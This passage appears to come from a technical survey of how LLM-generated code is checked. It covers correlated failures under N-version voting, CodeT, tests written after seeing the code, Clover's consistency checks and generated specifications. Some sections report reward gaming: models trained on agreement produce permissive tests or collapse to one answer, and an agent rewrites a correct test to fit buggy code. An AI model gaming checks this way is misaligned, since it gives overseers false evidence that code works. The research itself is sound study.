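Both results follow from the split between shared and private failures. The 419 shared inputs account for an average of 157 failures per program across all 48. The remaining 230 are failures that few or no other programs shared, and most of them come from the one program that failed 10,469 times. Voting removes nearly all of these, because two correct programs outvote the one that fails. It cannot remove a shared failure when at least two of the three programs have it, which happens in 5,406 groups, or 31%, so the average number of shared failures only falls from 157 to 131.

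The 95th percentile is insensitive to the private failures. About 38% of single programs and 31% of groups have the shared failures, so the worst 5% of each population is well within the portion that has them. But the maximum falls from 10,469 to 419.

Much of the improvement in the mean is also due to the single worst program. Without it, the mean would have fallen from about 173 to 123. Adding more programs to the vote would help only slowly, since the shared failures would still win in about 27% of groups of five. In 816 of the groups of three, all three programs belong to the group of 18, so there is no disagreement to reveal the shared failure. In the other affected groups, a correct program disagrees with the majority, which gives someone a reason to investigate.

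### Joint failures across 224 problems

One specification is not enough to show how typical this is. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming-contest problems, excluding those too easy or too hard to produce informative failures. For each problem, twelve models wrote programs in five languages under three kinds of prompt, with five samples per combination, for a total of 900 programs. The experimenters discarded the 41% of programs that failed a screen of three basic tests.

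They first compared pairs of programs. If one program fails four of ten tests and another fails five, they would share an average of 4 × 5 / 10 = 2 failures by chance. Four shared failures would be about 2.4 standard deviations above that average. Across all pairs, shared failures exceeded the chance level by an average of 2.04 standard deviations on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum allowed size. The excess on ordinary tests was statistically significant for about two-thirds of the pairs.

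To measure what this costs a majority vote, Nogueira and colleagues define redundancy effectiveness:

redundancy effectiveness = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability of the vote under independence − average reliability of its members)

A program or vote counts as correct on a problem only if it passes every test, and reliability is the fraction of cases in which it does. An effectiveness of 1 means that voting improves reliability as much as it would if the programs failed independently. A value of 0 means that voting brings no improvement, and a negative value means that the vote is less reliable than the average program in it.

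Average reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 with three versions and 0.91 with five. Voting therefore captured less than half of the available gain, since independent failures would have brought five versions to roughly 0.95. How much it captured depended mainly on the choice of models:

| Programs in the vote | Effectiveness, three versions | Effectiveness, five versions |
|---|---|---|
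| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| From the same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| In the same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| From the same kind of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| From different kinds of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Even the prompt that explicitly asked for unconventional solutions made little difference. Sampling the same model repeatedly is the easiest way to get several programs, but it loses about three-quarters of the potential gain.

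Votes of five programs from one model were more reliable than mixed votes, 0.94 against 0.91, because strong models passed the initial screen more often and so supplied more of the single-model groups. The most reliable pair of models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 0.97. No combination beat GPT-OSS alone, which scored 0.98.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs from 15 of the problems. In one problem about connections on a grid, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the grid's dimensions, and ignoring the layout. This is the opposite of the 1986 result, in which different mistakes made programs fail on the same inputs. So programs that fail on different inputs may still misunderstand the problem in the same way, and another set of inputs could make them fail together.

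The twelve models did not include the largest frontier systems, and newer models may behave differently. The choice of problems probably made failures more independent than they would be in an ordinary software project. Contest problems are stated precisely, and the ones selected have one correct output for each input, so models may have been less likely to misread vague requirements in the same way.

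### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Mixing models may be the most useful form of diversity, but its benefit depends on how different the models are. Kim and colleagues found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and they also looked for the causes. Among 349 models on one leaderboard, sharing a developer and sharing a base architecture each raised the rate of matching wrong answers by around seven percentage points. On another leaderboard, accuracy mattered more than the developer. Sharing a developer added 2.2 points, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy added about 5.5. A Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

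By contrast, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures were more distinct from those of other models. The two results may be compatible, because Kim's team counted identical wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, whereas Nogueira's counted failures on the same tests, regardless of the output. It is still unclear whether different models' programs will become more or less alike as the models improve.

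Comparing models two at a time can also hide how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three programs each fail on half of all inputs, and each pair fails together on a quarter, as independent programs would. All three might fail together on no inputs or on a quarter of them, and the pairwise rates would be the same.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often every model in a group fails on the same problem, using 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. On hard programming problems, 18 models all failed on 5 of 63, or 7.9%, although with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere between 2.6% and 17.6%. When every model is wrong, neither voting nor any other method that picks one of their answers can be right.

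How often every model fails on the same question depends heavily on the question's format. When Chen asked 79 science questions in multiple-choice form, at least one model got each of them right. Without the options, all the models failed on the same ten questions. When many models guess among a few options, there is a good chance that one of them will be right, but a model writing a program has no options to guess from. Multiple-choice tests therefore probably make failure by every model look rarer than it is for code.

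Chen found that diversity helps if the models are about equally good. Groups of three different models with similar accuracy beat three samples from the best single model by 2.7 percentage points on average. But across all groups of three from a pool of 15 models, a simple vote scored about ten points below the group's best member on the harder question set, because weaker models outvoted the best one.

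A correlation can also be converted into a number of independent votes. With k voters and an average correlation φ between their errors, the effective number is:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best single judge clearly beat the panel.

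All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. Their unanimous answers were therefore right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99% of the items on which they all agreed. Some of the errors may be defensible, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct and deliberately included many items on which the annotators disagreed. The effective number of votes can miss failures of the whole group because it depends only on pairwise correlations. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, where independence predicts fewer than one.

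### Redundancy without independence

Les Hatton argued in 1997 that N-version programming can be worthwhile even if the versions do not fail independently. In practice, the choice is between several ordinary versions and one very good one, and Hatton concluded that several versions were better value. Ron and colleagues present their results as support for this view.

The students' programs support voting better than the agents' programs do. On average, a single student program failed on 702 inputs per million, while a vote of three failed on 37. Independent failures would have given about one, so assuming independence would have greatly overstated the vote's reliability. Still, to match the vote, a development team would have had to make one program 19 times more reliable, and that might well have cost more than writing two more versions.

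Hatton's argument also assumes that voting keeps its relative advantage as the versions improve, and it may not. Knight and Leveson suggested that compilers and testing tend to catch the faults unique to one program and leave the shared ones. If so, better development removes the failures that voting would have removed. The agents' programs fit this account, since more than half never failed and most of the rest had the same fault.

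The effort needed to get one good version has also changed. In 1997 a much better program took much more labour, whereas in the 2026 experiments it took a better choice of model or agent. GPT-OSS alone matched or beat every combination in one study, and none of the admitted Codex programs failed in the other. But the experimenters knew which programs were best only because they had reference answers. A developer without such answers might pick the program that fails 10,469 times. A three-way vote would have limited the failures to 419, all caused by an error that at least two of the three programs shared.

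## Can generated tests check generated code?

Generated tests can expose errors in generated code, but they miss most of the harder ones, and they miss more if the model has seen the code before writing the tests. They are still useful alongside voting among programs, because a model can often work out the correct output for one small input even when it can't write a correct program for the task.

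### Programs and tests that agree

*CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to choose among generated programs using tests that are also unreliable. One language model writes many programs and many tests for the same task. The prompt for the tests contains the task description and an empty function but none of the programs. CodeT runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. Each group's score is the number of programs in it multiplied by the number of tests they pass. CodeT returns a program from the group with the highest score.

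The simpler rule of keeping only programs that pass every test can reject correct programs, because some of the tests are wrong. If one test in ten has the wrong expected output, a correct program will pass all twenty tests in a set only about 12% of the time. Counting how many tests a program passes, but not how many other programs pass the same tests, can favor a lone wrong program that passes many by luck. The combined score assumes that the programs and tests are independent random samples from the model, and that wrong programs rarely pass the same tests as one another.

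Suppose a model writes five programs and six tests for the largest-element function. Programs A and B are correct, C starts its running maximum at 0, D returns the last element, and E returns the first. The sixth test has the wrong expected output.

| Input | Expected output | A and B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [7] | 7 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| [5, 2, 10] | 10 | pass | pass | pass | fail |
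| [2, 6] | 6 | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| [4, 9, 1] | 9 | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| [-5, -2, -10] | −2 | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| [-3, -8] | 0 (wrong) | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| **Score** | | 2 × 5 = 10 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 × 1 = 1 |

The correct programs rank first, but if ranked only by the number of tests they pass, they would tie with C, which passes the wrong test that they fail. Chen and colleagues call a test "toxic" if some generated program passes it and the correct program doesn't.

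Now suppose the model makes the mistake about negative numbers more often, so D also starts at 0 and the fifth test expects 0 instead of −2. A and B pass four tests and score 8, but C and D pass all six and score 12, so CodeT returns a wrong program that has passed every test.

In the experiments, programs based on the same misreading also outranked correct ones. One task was to sort an array in ascending or descending order, depending on whether the sum of its first and last values was odd. The description was awkwardly worded, and some programs summed the whole array instead. CodeT ranked a group of four programs with this mistake first, ahead of a group of three that summed the right values.

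On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, CodeT raised the success rate of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 from 47.0% to 65.8%. Plurality voting on the programs' outputs reached 55.1%, so checking expected outputs more than doubled the gain. On much harder contest problems, the success rate rose only from 0.7% to 2.1%. These models are long out of date, but their failures are still informative. With one of the weaker models, CodeT ranked a wrong group of programs first on 53 problems for which at least one program was correct. Chen and colleagues attribute about a fifth of these failures to causes such as ambiguous descriptions and missed corner cases, and the rest to the model's failure to understand the task. The same model wrote the tests, so it could make the same mistakes in them.

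Researchers still use the method. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) includes it as a baseline, though with far fewer tests on longer problems to limit computation. Other systems add formal specifications to the comparison. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses agreement with generated programs to discard invalid tests. If most of the programs share an error, the tests that would expose it will look invalid and may be discarded.

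### Tests written after the code

CodeT keeps the programs out of the test prompt, but people who use coding agents often ask for a program and then for its tests in the same conversation. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how this affects the tests. Five models wrote ten programs for each task in three sets of Python problems. From the programs that ran but gave wrong outputs, they discarded those that failed more than half of the reference tests, then chose the one per task whose fault was hardest to expose.

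The model then wrote tests, either in a conversation that already contained the faulty program or in a new one that contained only the description. A test detected the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference program. Tests written with the faulty program in the conversation detected about 14% of the faults, and tests written from the description alone detected 25%. All five models did better without the code.

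The description seems to have had little influence once the code was visible. In a separate comparison, adding the faulty program to the description lowered detection by 13.2 percentage points on average. Then removing the description lowered it by only another 1.9 points.

Prompting strategies did not solve the problem. The experimenters told the models to summarise the code before writing tests, reason step by step, or check their tests by answering verification questions. Detection was still 13 to 16 points lower than with the description alone, which was no better than simply showing the model the code. With the verification questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote nearly twice as many tests as it did from the description, but those tests found fewer faults.

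The tests executed more than 90% of the program's lines in all but one combination of model and method, so low coverage does not explain the difference. Tests written from the description detected more faults than the others, even though they often reached the faulty behaviour less frequently. This is probably because a model that is shown the code often picks an input that exposes the fault, then records the program's wrong output as the expected one.

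Even the better method missed three-quarters of the faults. It would probably catch a larger share in ordinary faulty programs, because the experimenters chose faults that were hard to expose. The experiment included no correct programs, so it doesn't show how often the tests would raise false alarms.

### Bugs that the model did not write

In that experiment, a model might have repeated its own mistake even without seeing the code. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, avoided this ambiguity by using bugs from open-source Java projects. Their data contain a buggy and a fixed version of each of 318 methods. They call a test misguided if it passes on the buggy version and fails on the fixed one, and effective if it does the opposite.

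One method compares two pieces of text. It should treat "abc" as equal to a StringBuilder (another Java type for text) that contains "abc", but the buggy version returns false. A model given this version wrote a test that expected false.

The table gives averages for 11 models, two of which the experimenters ran both with and without extended reasoning. Most of the remaining tests passed on both versions or on neither.

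| What the model saw | Misguided tests | Effective tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 0.46% | 8.51% |
| Buggy code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Buggy code and a generated description | 3.80% | 3.17% |
| Generated description only | 2.69% | 4.50% |
| Generated description only, written after looking for bugs | 1.91% | 4.98% |

When given buggy code, the models wrote more tests that accepted the bug as correct behavior than tests that exposed it. The models that wrote the most effective tests from fixed code also tended to write the most tests that accepted bugs when given buggy code, with a correlation of 0.90.

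In the last two rows, the model first describes what the method is supposed to do, and this description then replaces the code in the test prompt. At least one test exposed the bug in 73 methods on average, up from 45, and in 87 when the model looked for bugs before writing the description. Leaving the code in the prompt removed nearly all of this benefit, even if the model also had the description or an instruction to look for bugs.

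Descriptions sometimes preserve the bug they were meant to filter out. Two reviewers found that 48 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 318 descriptions did so, and those 48 account for more than half of the methods for which the model still wrote misguided tests.

False alarms were common whether or not the model saw the code. On correct code, 37% of the tests written from the code failed, as did 39% of those written from a generated description. When the method was buggy and the model had only the basic description, about 16% of the tests failed on both the buggy and correct versions, and 4.5% were effective. So only about one in five failing tests revealed the real bug.

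### Where the expected outputs come from

If the model cannot see the code, it must work out the expected outputs from another source. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) varied this source while keeping the program, the test-writing model and the number of tests the same. Haeri and Ghelichi wrote small Python tasks whose short descriptions omit requirements, such as what the function should do with invalid input. One version of the test prompt contained the description and an instruction to cover invalid inputs and edge cases. The other contained the description and a full list of rules in plain English, which they call a specification, though it is not a formal one.

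In the main experiment, 30 of 48 programs were faulty:

| Test prompt | Faulty programs exposed |
|---|---|
| Description only | 0 of 30 |
| Description only, twice as many tests | 3 of 30 |
| Description and instruction to cover edge cases | 18 of 30 |
| Description and rules, as a paragraph | 27 of 30 |
| Description and rules, one test per rule | 30 of 30 |

The rules also prevented false alarms. On three tasks with less obvious requirements, tests written with only the edge-case instruction rejected correct code in 33% of checks, while tests written from the rules never did. On functions from Python's standard library, the false-alarm rates were 68% and 0%. One task was to convert a positive integer to a spreadsheet column name. All three sets of tests written without the rules required an error for an input of 0, although the reference program returns an empty string. A coding agent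 that trusted such a test would change a correct program to meet an unstated requirement.

These results don't show that a model can recover requirements that the description omits. The rules gave the test writer information that the program writer lacked, and rules that a model derived from the description alone provided only part of the benefit. The tasks were also small, and the experimenters chose them because they had hidden requirements. On eight algorithmic tasks with clear descriptions, they found no bugs in 45 programs, so better tests could not help.

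### Trying until the tests pass

A short formula shows how quickly repeated attempts weaken a set of tests. Let r be the probability that a wrong program passes on a single attempt. If the attempts are independent and all the programs are wrong, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes is:

1 − (1 − r)^k

With r = 2% and 50 attempts, this is 64%.

Suppose a model always solves half of its tasks and never solves the other half. With one attempt at each of 100 tasks, the tests accept 50 correct programs and, on average, one wrong one, so about 2% of the accepted programs are wrong. With up to 50 attempts per task, the tests accept the same 50 correct programs and about 32 wrong ones, so 39% are wrong. The share of wrong programs rises even though the tests are unchanged, because the extra attempts only affect tasks that the model can't solve.

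The outcome also depends on how r varies across tasks. If wrong programs pass 20% of the time on one task in ten and never on the others, the average is still 2%. Fifty attempts will then almost certainly produce a false agreement on each of the weakly tested tasks and none on the others, so false agreements are limited to 10% of the unsolved tasks. An agent that reads the failure messages may need fewer attempts than the formula gives, because it can change the specific behavior that failed.

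CodeT also generates many programs, but its score favours large groups, and a wrong program that passes by luck is likely to be in a small group. An agent that stops at the first program to pass has no groups to compare, so it may accept one that passed by luck.

Letting the agent revise the tests as well makes it even easier for code and tests to agree. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), a model writes the tests before the program, so the program can't influence them at first, but after each run the model can revise both. Haeri and Ghelichi tried a similar loop and found that the model could rewrite a correct test to match buggy code. The loop produced correct programs 72% of the time, no more often than the simple edge-case instruction did with the same model.

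Zhao and colleagues also let models repair failing tests over three rounds. When the models could see the buggy code, each gained about 32 misguided tests and 18 effective ones on average. When they saw only a generated description, each gained 18 misguided tests and 36 effective ones. This fits a broader pattern that Chu, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation*, a review of 178 publications. Feedback from compiling and running tests helps make them executable, but its effects on the correctness of expected outputs and on fault detection vary.

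### Training for agreement

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself to make rewarded outputs more likely. If agreement is rewarded, the model may learn to produce agreement without becoming more accurate.

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents CURE, a method that trains one model to write both programs and tests. CURE needs no reference programs, but it does need some tests known to be right, because it bases rewards on these rather than on agreement alone between generated programs and tests. A program earns a reward for passing the trusted tests and counts as correct only if it passes all of them. A generated test earns a reward if it accepts every correct program, and the reward grows with the number of wrong programs it rejects. A test that fails a correct program receives a penalty for each wrong program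 it accepts.

The reward for tests follows from a calculation about when more tests help. Let a be the probability that a generated test is right, b the probability that a wrong program passes a right test, and c the probability that a wrong program passes a wrong test. A correct program passes all the right tests and fails all the wrong ones, so it passes a fraction a of them. A wrong program passes a fraction ab + (1 − a)c. Given enough independent tests, the correct program will pass more of them than the wrong one only if:

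a(1 − b) > (1 − a)c

If 80% of tests are right, b = 0.4 and c = 0.1, then the left side is 0.48 and the right side is 0.02, so more tests make the choice more reliable. If only 30% are right, b = 0.8 and c = 0.3, then the left side is 0.06 and the right side is 0.21, so more tests make the wrong program more likely to win. Shared errors raise c because a wrong test may expect exactly the wrong program's output.

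Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models with CURE and tested them on five sets of programming problems. On average, accuracy rose by 37.8 percentage points for generated tests, 5.3 points for single programs, and 9.0 points for choosing among 16 programs with 16 generated tests. When they rewarded tests merely for accepting all correct programs, the tests became more permissive, and wrong programs passed correct tests 42.2% of the time, compared with 36.5% under the full reward. A smaller model trained with CURE then wrote tests for training another model, and the gains were comparable to those from trusted tests. That training still relied on trusted tests indirectly, because the model that wrote its tests had learned from them.

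Some later methods train the program writer and the test writer against each other. *RM -RF* (2026) describes UTRL, in which one model learns to write tests that catch bugs in another model's code, while the other learns to write code that passes them. A small Qwen model trained this way wrote better tests than GPT-4.1. *Code-A1* (2026) also trains the two as adversaries.

Other researchers train models without any trusted answers. In *TTRL* (2025), the model answers the same question 64 times, the most common answer becomes the label, and answers that match it earn a reward. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses the same idea and predicts that it will work as long as majority answers are more accurate than single ones. Training on majority answers has improved models in some studies, but *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) lists several in which it collapsed, including the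 2025 self-training study. It calls the question of when such training works unsettled.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) partly explains this by proving that this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. In the earlier string problem, where 23% of GPT-4o's programs shared one error and 7% were correct, a similar reward would eventually leave only programs with that error. Any two samples would then agree, so their agreement would not be evidence that they were correct.

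A collapsed model can give the same answer to unrelated questions. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that answered 0 to a question about a sugar solution and to another about the speed of a wheel. Its reasoning contained the correct answer each time, but answering 0 earned the full reward because all its samples agreed.

Two studies propose remedies. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds verification with external tools, so that a popular wrong answer doesn't keep gaining votes. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks how dominant the leading answer is and how often it changes, and intervenes during training. Both can be measured without knowing the correct answer, but by themselves they can't distinguish a stable correct answer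 from a stable wrong one.

These collapses involved questions with short final answers. The equivalent for code might be a model writing tests that almost any program passes. The permissive tests under CURE's simpler reward are a mild version of this.

### What each generator should see

The evidence supports a fairly simple rule: the test writer should work from the requirements and never from the program.

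| Task | Show the model | Withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the program | The description and any tests meant for debugging | The tests that will decide whether to accept the program |
| Writing the tests | The description, the function's name and inputs, and any further requirements | The program, its outputs and the conversation that produced it |
| Repairing the tests | Compiler errors | The program's outputs, which the model could copy as expected values |

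A new conversation is enough to hide the program, even if the same model writes the tests. Switching to another model without hiding the program is not enough, because the Java experiments show that models copy bugs they didn't write. If existing code has no description, a developer can have a model write one, then remove the code before asking for tests. A person should check the description, since it may include the code's bugs.

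Hiding the program from the test generator doesn't help if the code and test generators misread the description in the same way, or if the description omits a requirement. Someone who knows what the program is for has to supply the missing requirement.

Hidden tests also become less informative each time the model writing the program learns whether it has passed. Even if the model never sees the tests, fifty rounds of pass-or-fail feedback give it fifty attempts to pass them. It is safer to debug with one set of tests and run a second set only once, at the end.

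## How are code, formal specification and description checked against one another?

Generated specifications need checking as much as generated tests do. Clover, a system Sun and colleagues first posted in 2023, compares the program, specification and description in pairs, in both directions. It accepts a program only if all six checks succeed.

### Clover's six checks

One of Clover's six checks is a proof that the program meets the specification. In each of the other five, a model sees only one artifact and regenerates another from it. Clover then compares the regenerated version with the original. For example, if a specification captures everything a program does, a model should be able to rebuild an equivalent program from the specification alone.

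Sun and colleagues used GPT-4 and wrote the programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Clover compares two versions of each type of artifact in a different way. For specifications, Dafny tries to prove that the two versions have equivalent preconditions and equivalent postconditions. Two programs count as equivalent if they give the same outputs on five chosen inputs. For descriptions, GPT-4 judges in a separate call whether both describe exactly the same behaviour. Each artifact has to determine a single output for every input, so Clover can't handle inexact tasks.

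The table shows how each check performed on 60 correct programs and on 60 variants with a weakened specification. A check that is given ten attempts succeeds if at least one of them does.

| Check | Method of comparison | Correct programs accepted, one attempt | Correct programs accepted, ten attempts | Weakened specifications rejected, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program against specification | Proof | 60 | 60 | 0 |
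| Specification → program | Outputs on five inputs | 53 | 57 | 16 |
| Description → specification | Proof of equivalence | 51 | 53 | 60 |
| Specification → description | GPT-4's judgement | 60 | 60 | 13 |
| Program → description | GPT-4's judgement | 58 | 60 | 0 |
| Description → program | Outputs on five inputs | 49 | 56 | 4 |

### The largest-element function

The largest-element function is one of the 60 programs. In Sun and colleagues' walkthrough, GPT-4 rebuilt its code, specification and description correctly on the first try.

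If we drop "the result is in the array" from the postcondition, as before, the program still meets the postcondition, so the proof succeeds. The checks from program to description and from description to program don't use the postcondition, so they can't detect the change.

The specification → program check might catch the weakened postcondition, because it allows results that are too large. But a model will probably guess that the maximum is wanted and write the usual function, whose outputs match the original's. Sun and colleagues saw GPT-4 write correct programs from incomplete specifications, and replaced the function names with neutral ones to make such guessing harder.

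A description generated from the specification should describe a value at least as large as every element, with no mention of the value being in the array. Comparing it with the original description is the weak point here, because GPT-4 was good at spotting contradictions between two descriptions but often overlooked information that one of them left out.

The description-to-specification check catches the error. GPT-4 writes a postcondition with both halves from the English description, and Dafny cannot prove it equivalent to the weakened one. In the experiment, this check rejected all 60 weakened specifications. It depended on an exact comparison and on GPT-4 writing the right specification from the description. If GPT-4 had left out the same half, Dafny could have proved the two weak postconditions equivalent.

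The description → program check would catch the faulty program that starts its maximum at 0, because the five inputs for this function include an array of five negative numbers. The experimenters chose those inputs by hand.

### What a single check can establish

Sun and colleagues prove a theorem about one reconstruction, from an artifact x to an artifact y. Let f(x) be the model's most likely translation of x, with equivalent versions counted as one. The check draws a translation from the model and accepts the pair if the translation is equivalent to y. The theorem rests on two assumptions:

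- **The most likely translation is usually the right one.** If x and y are truly consistent, y matches f(x) with probability c₁, which is close to 1. If they are inconsistent, y matches f(x) with probability c₀, which is close to 0.
- **The model's output is concentrated on that translation.** When x and y are consistent and y matches f(x), the model produces f(x) with probability at least l. When they are inconsistent and y doesn't match f(x), the model produces any particular alternative with probability at most u, which is negligible. Each bound holds for at least a fraction p_c of the pairs concerned.

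If the comparison itself makes no mistakes, then:

probability of accepting a consistent pair ≥ l · p_c · c₁

probability of accepting an inconsistent pair ≤ c₀ + (1 − c₀) · (p_c · u + 1 − p_c)

If l = 0.3, c₁ = p_c = 0.95 and c₀ = u = 0.02, the check accepts at least 27% of consistent pairs and at most 8.8% of inconsistent ones with one attempt. If it makes ten attempts and accepts when any of them matches, these figures become 88% and 24%. Repetition widens the gap, as Sun and colleagues intended, but it also nearly triples the upper limit on false agreement. The experiment showed a similar drawback, as specification → program rejected 26 of the weakened specifications with one attempt but only 16 with ten.

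No number of attempts can bring the limit below c₀, the probability that a wrong artifact is the translation the model is most likely to produce. This term accounts for shared errors in the theorem, and its size depends on where the wrong artifacts come from. A person who weakens a specification by hand will seldom produce the version the model would have written, but an error the same model made earlier may well be one it tends to repeat. In the string problem discussed earlier, description → program with one attempt would accept a program with GPT-4o's common mistake 23% of the time and a correct program only 7% of the time.

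### Combining the checks

The theorem covers only one check, and Sun and colleagues do not multiply the results for all six because the checks are not independent. With one attempt per check, Clover accepted 75% of the correct programs, whereas multiplying the six acceptance rates, as if the checks were independent, gives 59%. Easy programs tend to pass every check, much as every version in N-version programming handles easy inputs correctly.

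For wrong programs, multiplying the checks' acceptance rates could overestimate or underestimate how many pass every check. One group of 60 variants had a weakened specification and a description weakened to match. Multiplying the group's ten-attempt acceptance rates predicts that three or four would pass every check, but none did. The checks seem to have complemented one another here, although some rejections may have come from failed reconstructions, such as invalid Dafny syntax, rather than from GPT-4 noticing the error.

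### Results from 2023

Sun and colleagues wrote four wrong variants of each of the 60 textbook-level programs. One had a changed description, one a weakened specification, one a weakened specification and description, and one a changed program and specification that still agreed with each other. All 240 variants passed the Dafny verifier. Clover accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs with one attempt per check and 52 with ten, and accepted no wrong variants either time. Because there were 60 variants of each kind, the true acceptance rate for any one kind could still be up to about 5%.

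In another experiment, GPT-4 wrote both the program and the specification from the description, twenty times per task. About 650 of the 1,200 results were wrong, and Clover accepted none of them. GPT-4 produced at least one correct result for 41 of the tasks, and Clover accepted a correct one for 39 of these. This trial is more realistic than the one with handmade variants, because the errors came from the same model that did the checking. But many of the 650 probably failed to compile or verify, so they could be caught without any reconstruction.

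Sun and colleagues also ran Clover on an existing set of 50 Dafny programs, 33 of which it could handle. It accepted 24 and rejected nine, six of them because of errors in the dataset. In four of these six, the precondition excluded inputs that the description allowed, such as empty arrays. A fifth function should report whether one list occurs inside another, but its postcondition amounts to "if the list occurs, then true", which holds whatever the function does. Dafny had therefore verified the function even though its last line sets the result to false for every input. The sixth function checks whether n is a perfect square. When it answers "no", its postcondition requires only that no square smaller than n equals n, which is always true.

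These results are weak evidence of what current models could do with the same checks. With CodeLlama-34b, an open model of the time, Clover accepted only two of the 60 correct programs because the model could rebuild very little Dafny.

### When all three artifacts are wrong

Sun and colleagues left out variants in which the description, specification and program are all wrong. They acknowledge that Clover can't detect an edge case missing from all three, but they expect this to be rare because models learn from human writing and should usually share human understanding. They report that they had not seen it in their experiments.

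Those experiments could hardly have shown this, because none of the wrong variants was of this kind, and when GPT-4 wrote the programs and specifications, it worked from a correct description. The model that assumed arrays never contain negative numbers would pass every check if it also wrote that assumption into the description. The nine shared misunderstandings among AuXSpec's 300 problems suggest that such errors are rare, but still too common to ignore if the checks are supposed to replace human review.

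Clark Barrett, one of Clover's developers, later co-wrote *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026), which warns that two formal versions of a sentence can agree even when neither expresses what the sentence means. The paper treats agreement as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful translation.

### How good are generated specifications?

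Clover's most effective check requires the model to write a correct specification from a description. Several 2026 studies measured how often models can do this, and models are still weak at it.

*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces VeriCodeBench, a set of 400 tasks divided equally among C, Java, Rust and Python. The model first writes a specification from the requirement, then a program that must verify against it. It can't change the specification afterwards. A solver then tests whether the specification covers every obligation on a handwritten list. The model succeeds only if the program verifies and the specification is complete.

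Four models working without repair produced a verified program for 71% of the tasks on average, but they succeeded on only about 44%. So nearly four in ten of the verified programs had met an incomplete specification. The true share may be somewhat lower, because the scoring gives no credit for clauses that the solver can't interpret. The results for Claude Sonnet 5, the strongest of the four, show how much the gap varies by language:

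| Language | Programs verified, of 100 | Also with a complete specification |
|---|---|---|
| C | 73 | 30 |
| Java | 90 | 65 |
| Rust | 96 | 68 |
| Python | 79 | 76 |

One Python task was to write a function that returns x if a flag is true and y if it is false. Claude Sonnet 5 specified only the true case, so a program could return anything when the flag was false and still satisfy the specification.

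Repairing programs until they verify does little about this. With feedback from the verifier, DeepSeek V3.2's verified C programs rose from 34 to 60, but its successes rose only from 8 to 11. Qian and colleagues also had the models list the constraints in each requirement before writing the specification. Average coverage of the obligations rose from 72% to 78%, but the share of programs that verified fell from 71% to 66%, probably because fuller specifications are harder to satisfy. A developer who chooses a model or prompt by how often its programs verify may therefore get weaker specifications. Kimi-K2.7-Code verified 91 Rust programs whether it used its own specifications or reference ones, but its own were complete for only 57 of the 91.

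*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,081 Rust programs that had verified against specifications written by models. About 1.5% of the specifications excluded every input or allowed every output. Partial omissions were more common. For example, one function should return a shortest list from a collection, but its specification fixed only the length of the result and didn't require it to be in the collection. For the collection {[1, 2], [3]}, the specification would accept [9]. The weakened largest-element specification has the same omission.

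Verus could prove that 69% of the specifications were at least as strong as a reference and that 47% were equivalent to it. But for more than half of the artifacts that Wang and colleagues flagged, a failed proof was the only evidence of a defect. A review also labelled 36 of 61 suspicious-looking references as likely defective. After the experimenters repaired one of them, 10 of the 11 specifications that had failed against it were equivalent to the repaired version. Several of the models, including GPT-4o, were fairly old, so newer ones may do better.

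Concrete examples are a weaker test than a proof of equivalence. About 24% of the verified artifacts failed on at least one input or output with a known verdict. Verus could prove equivalence to the reference for only 63% of the artifacts that passed every available case.

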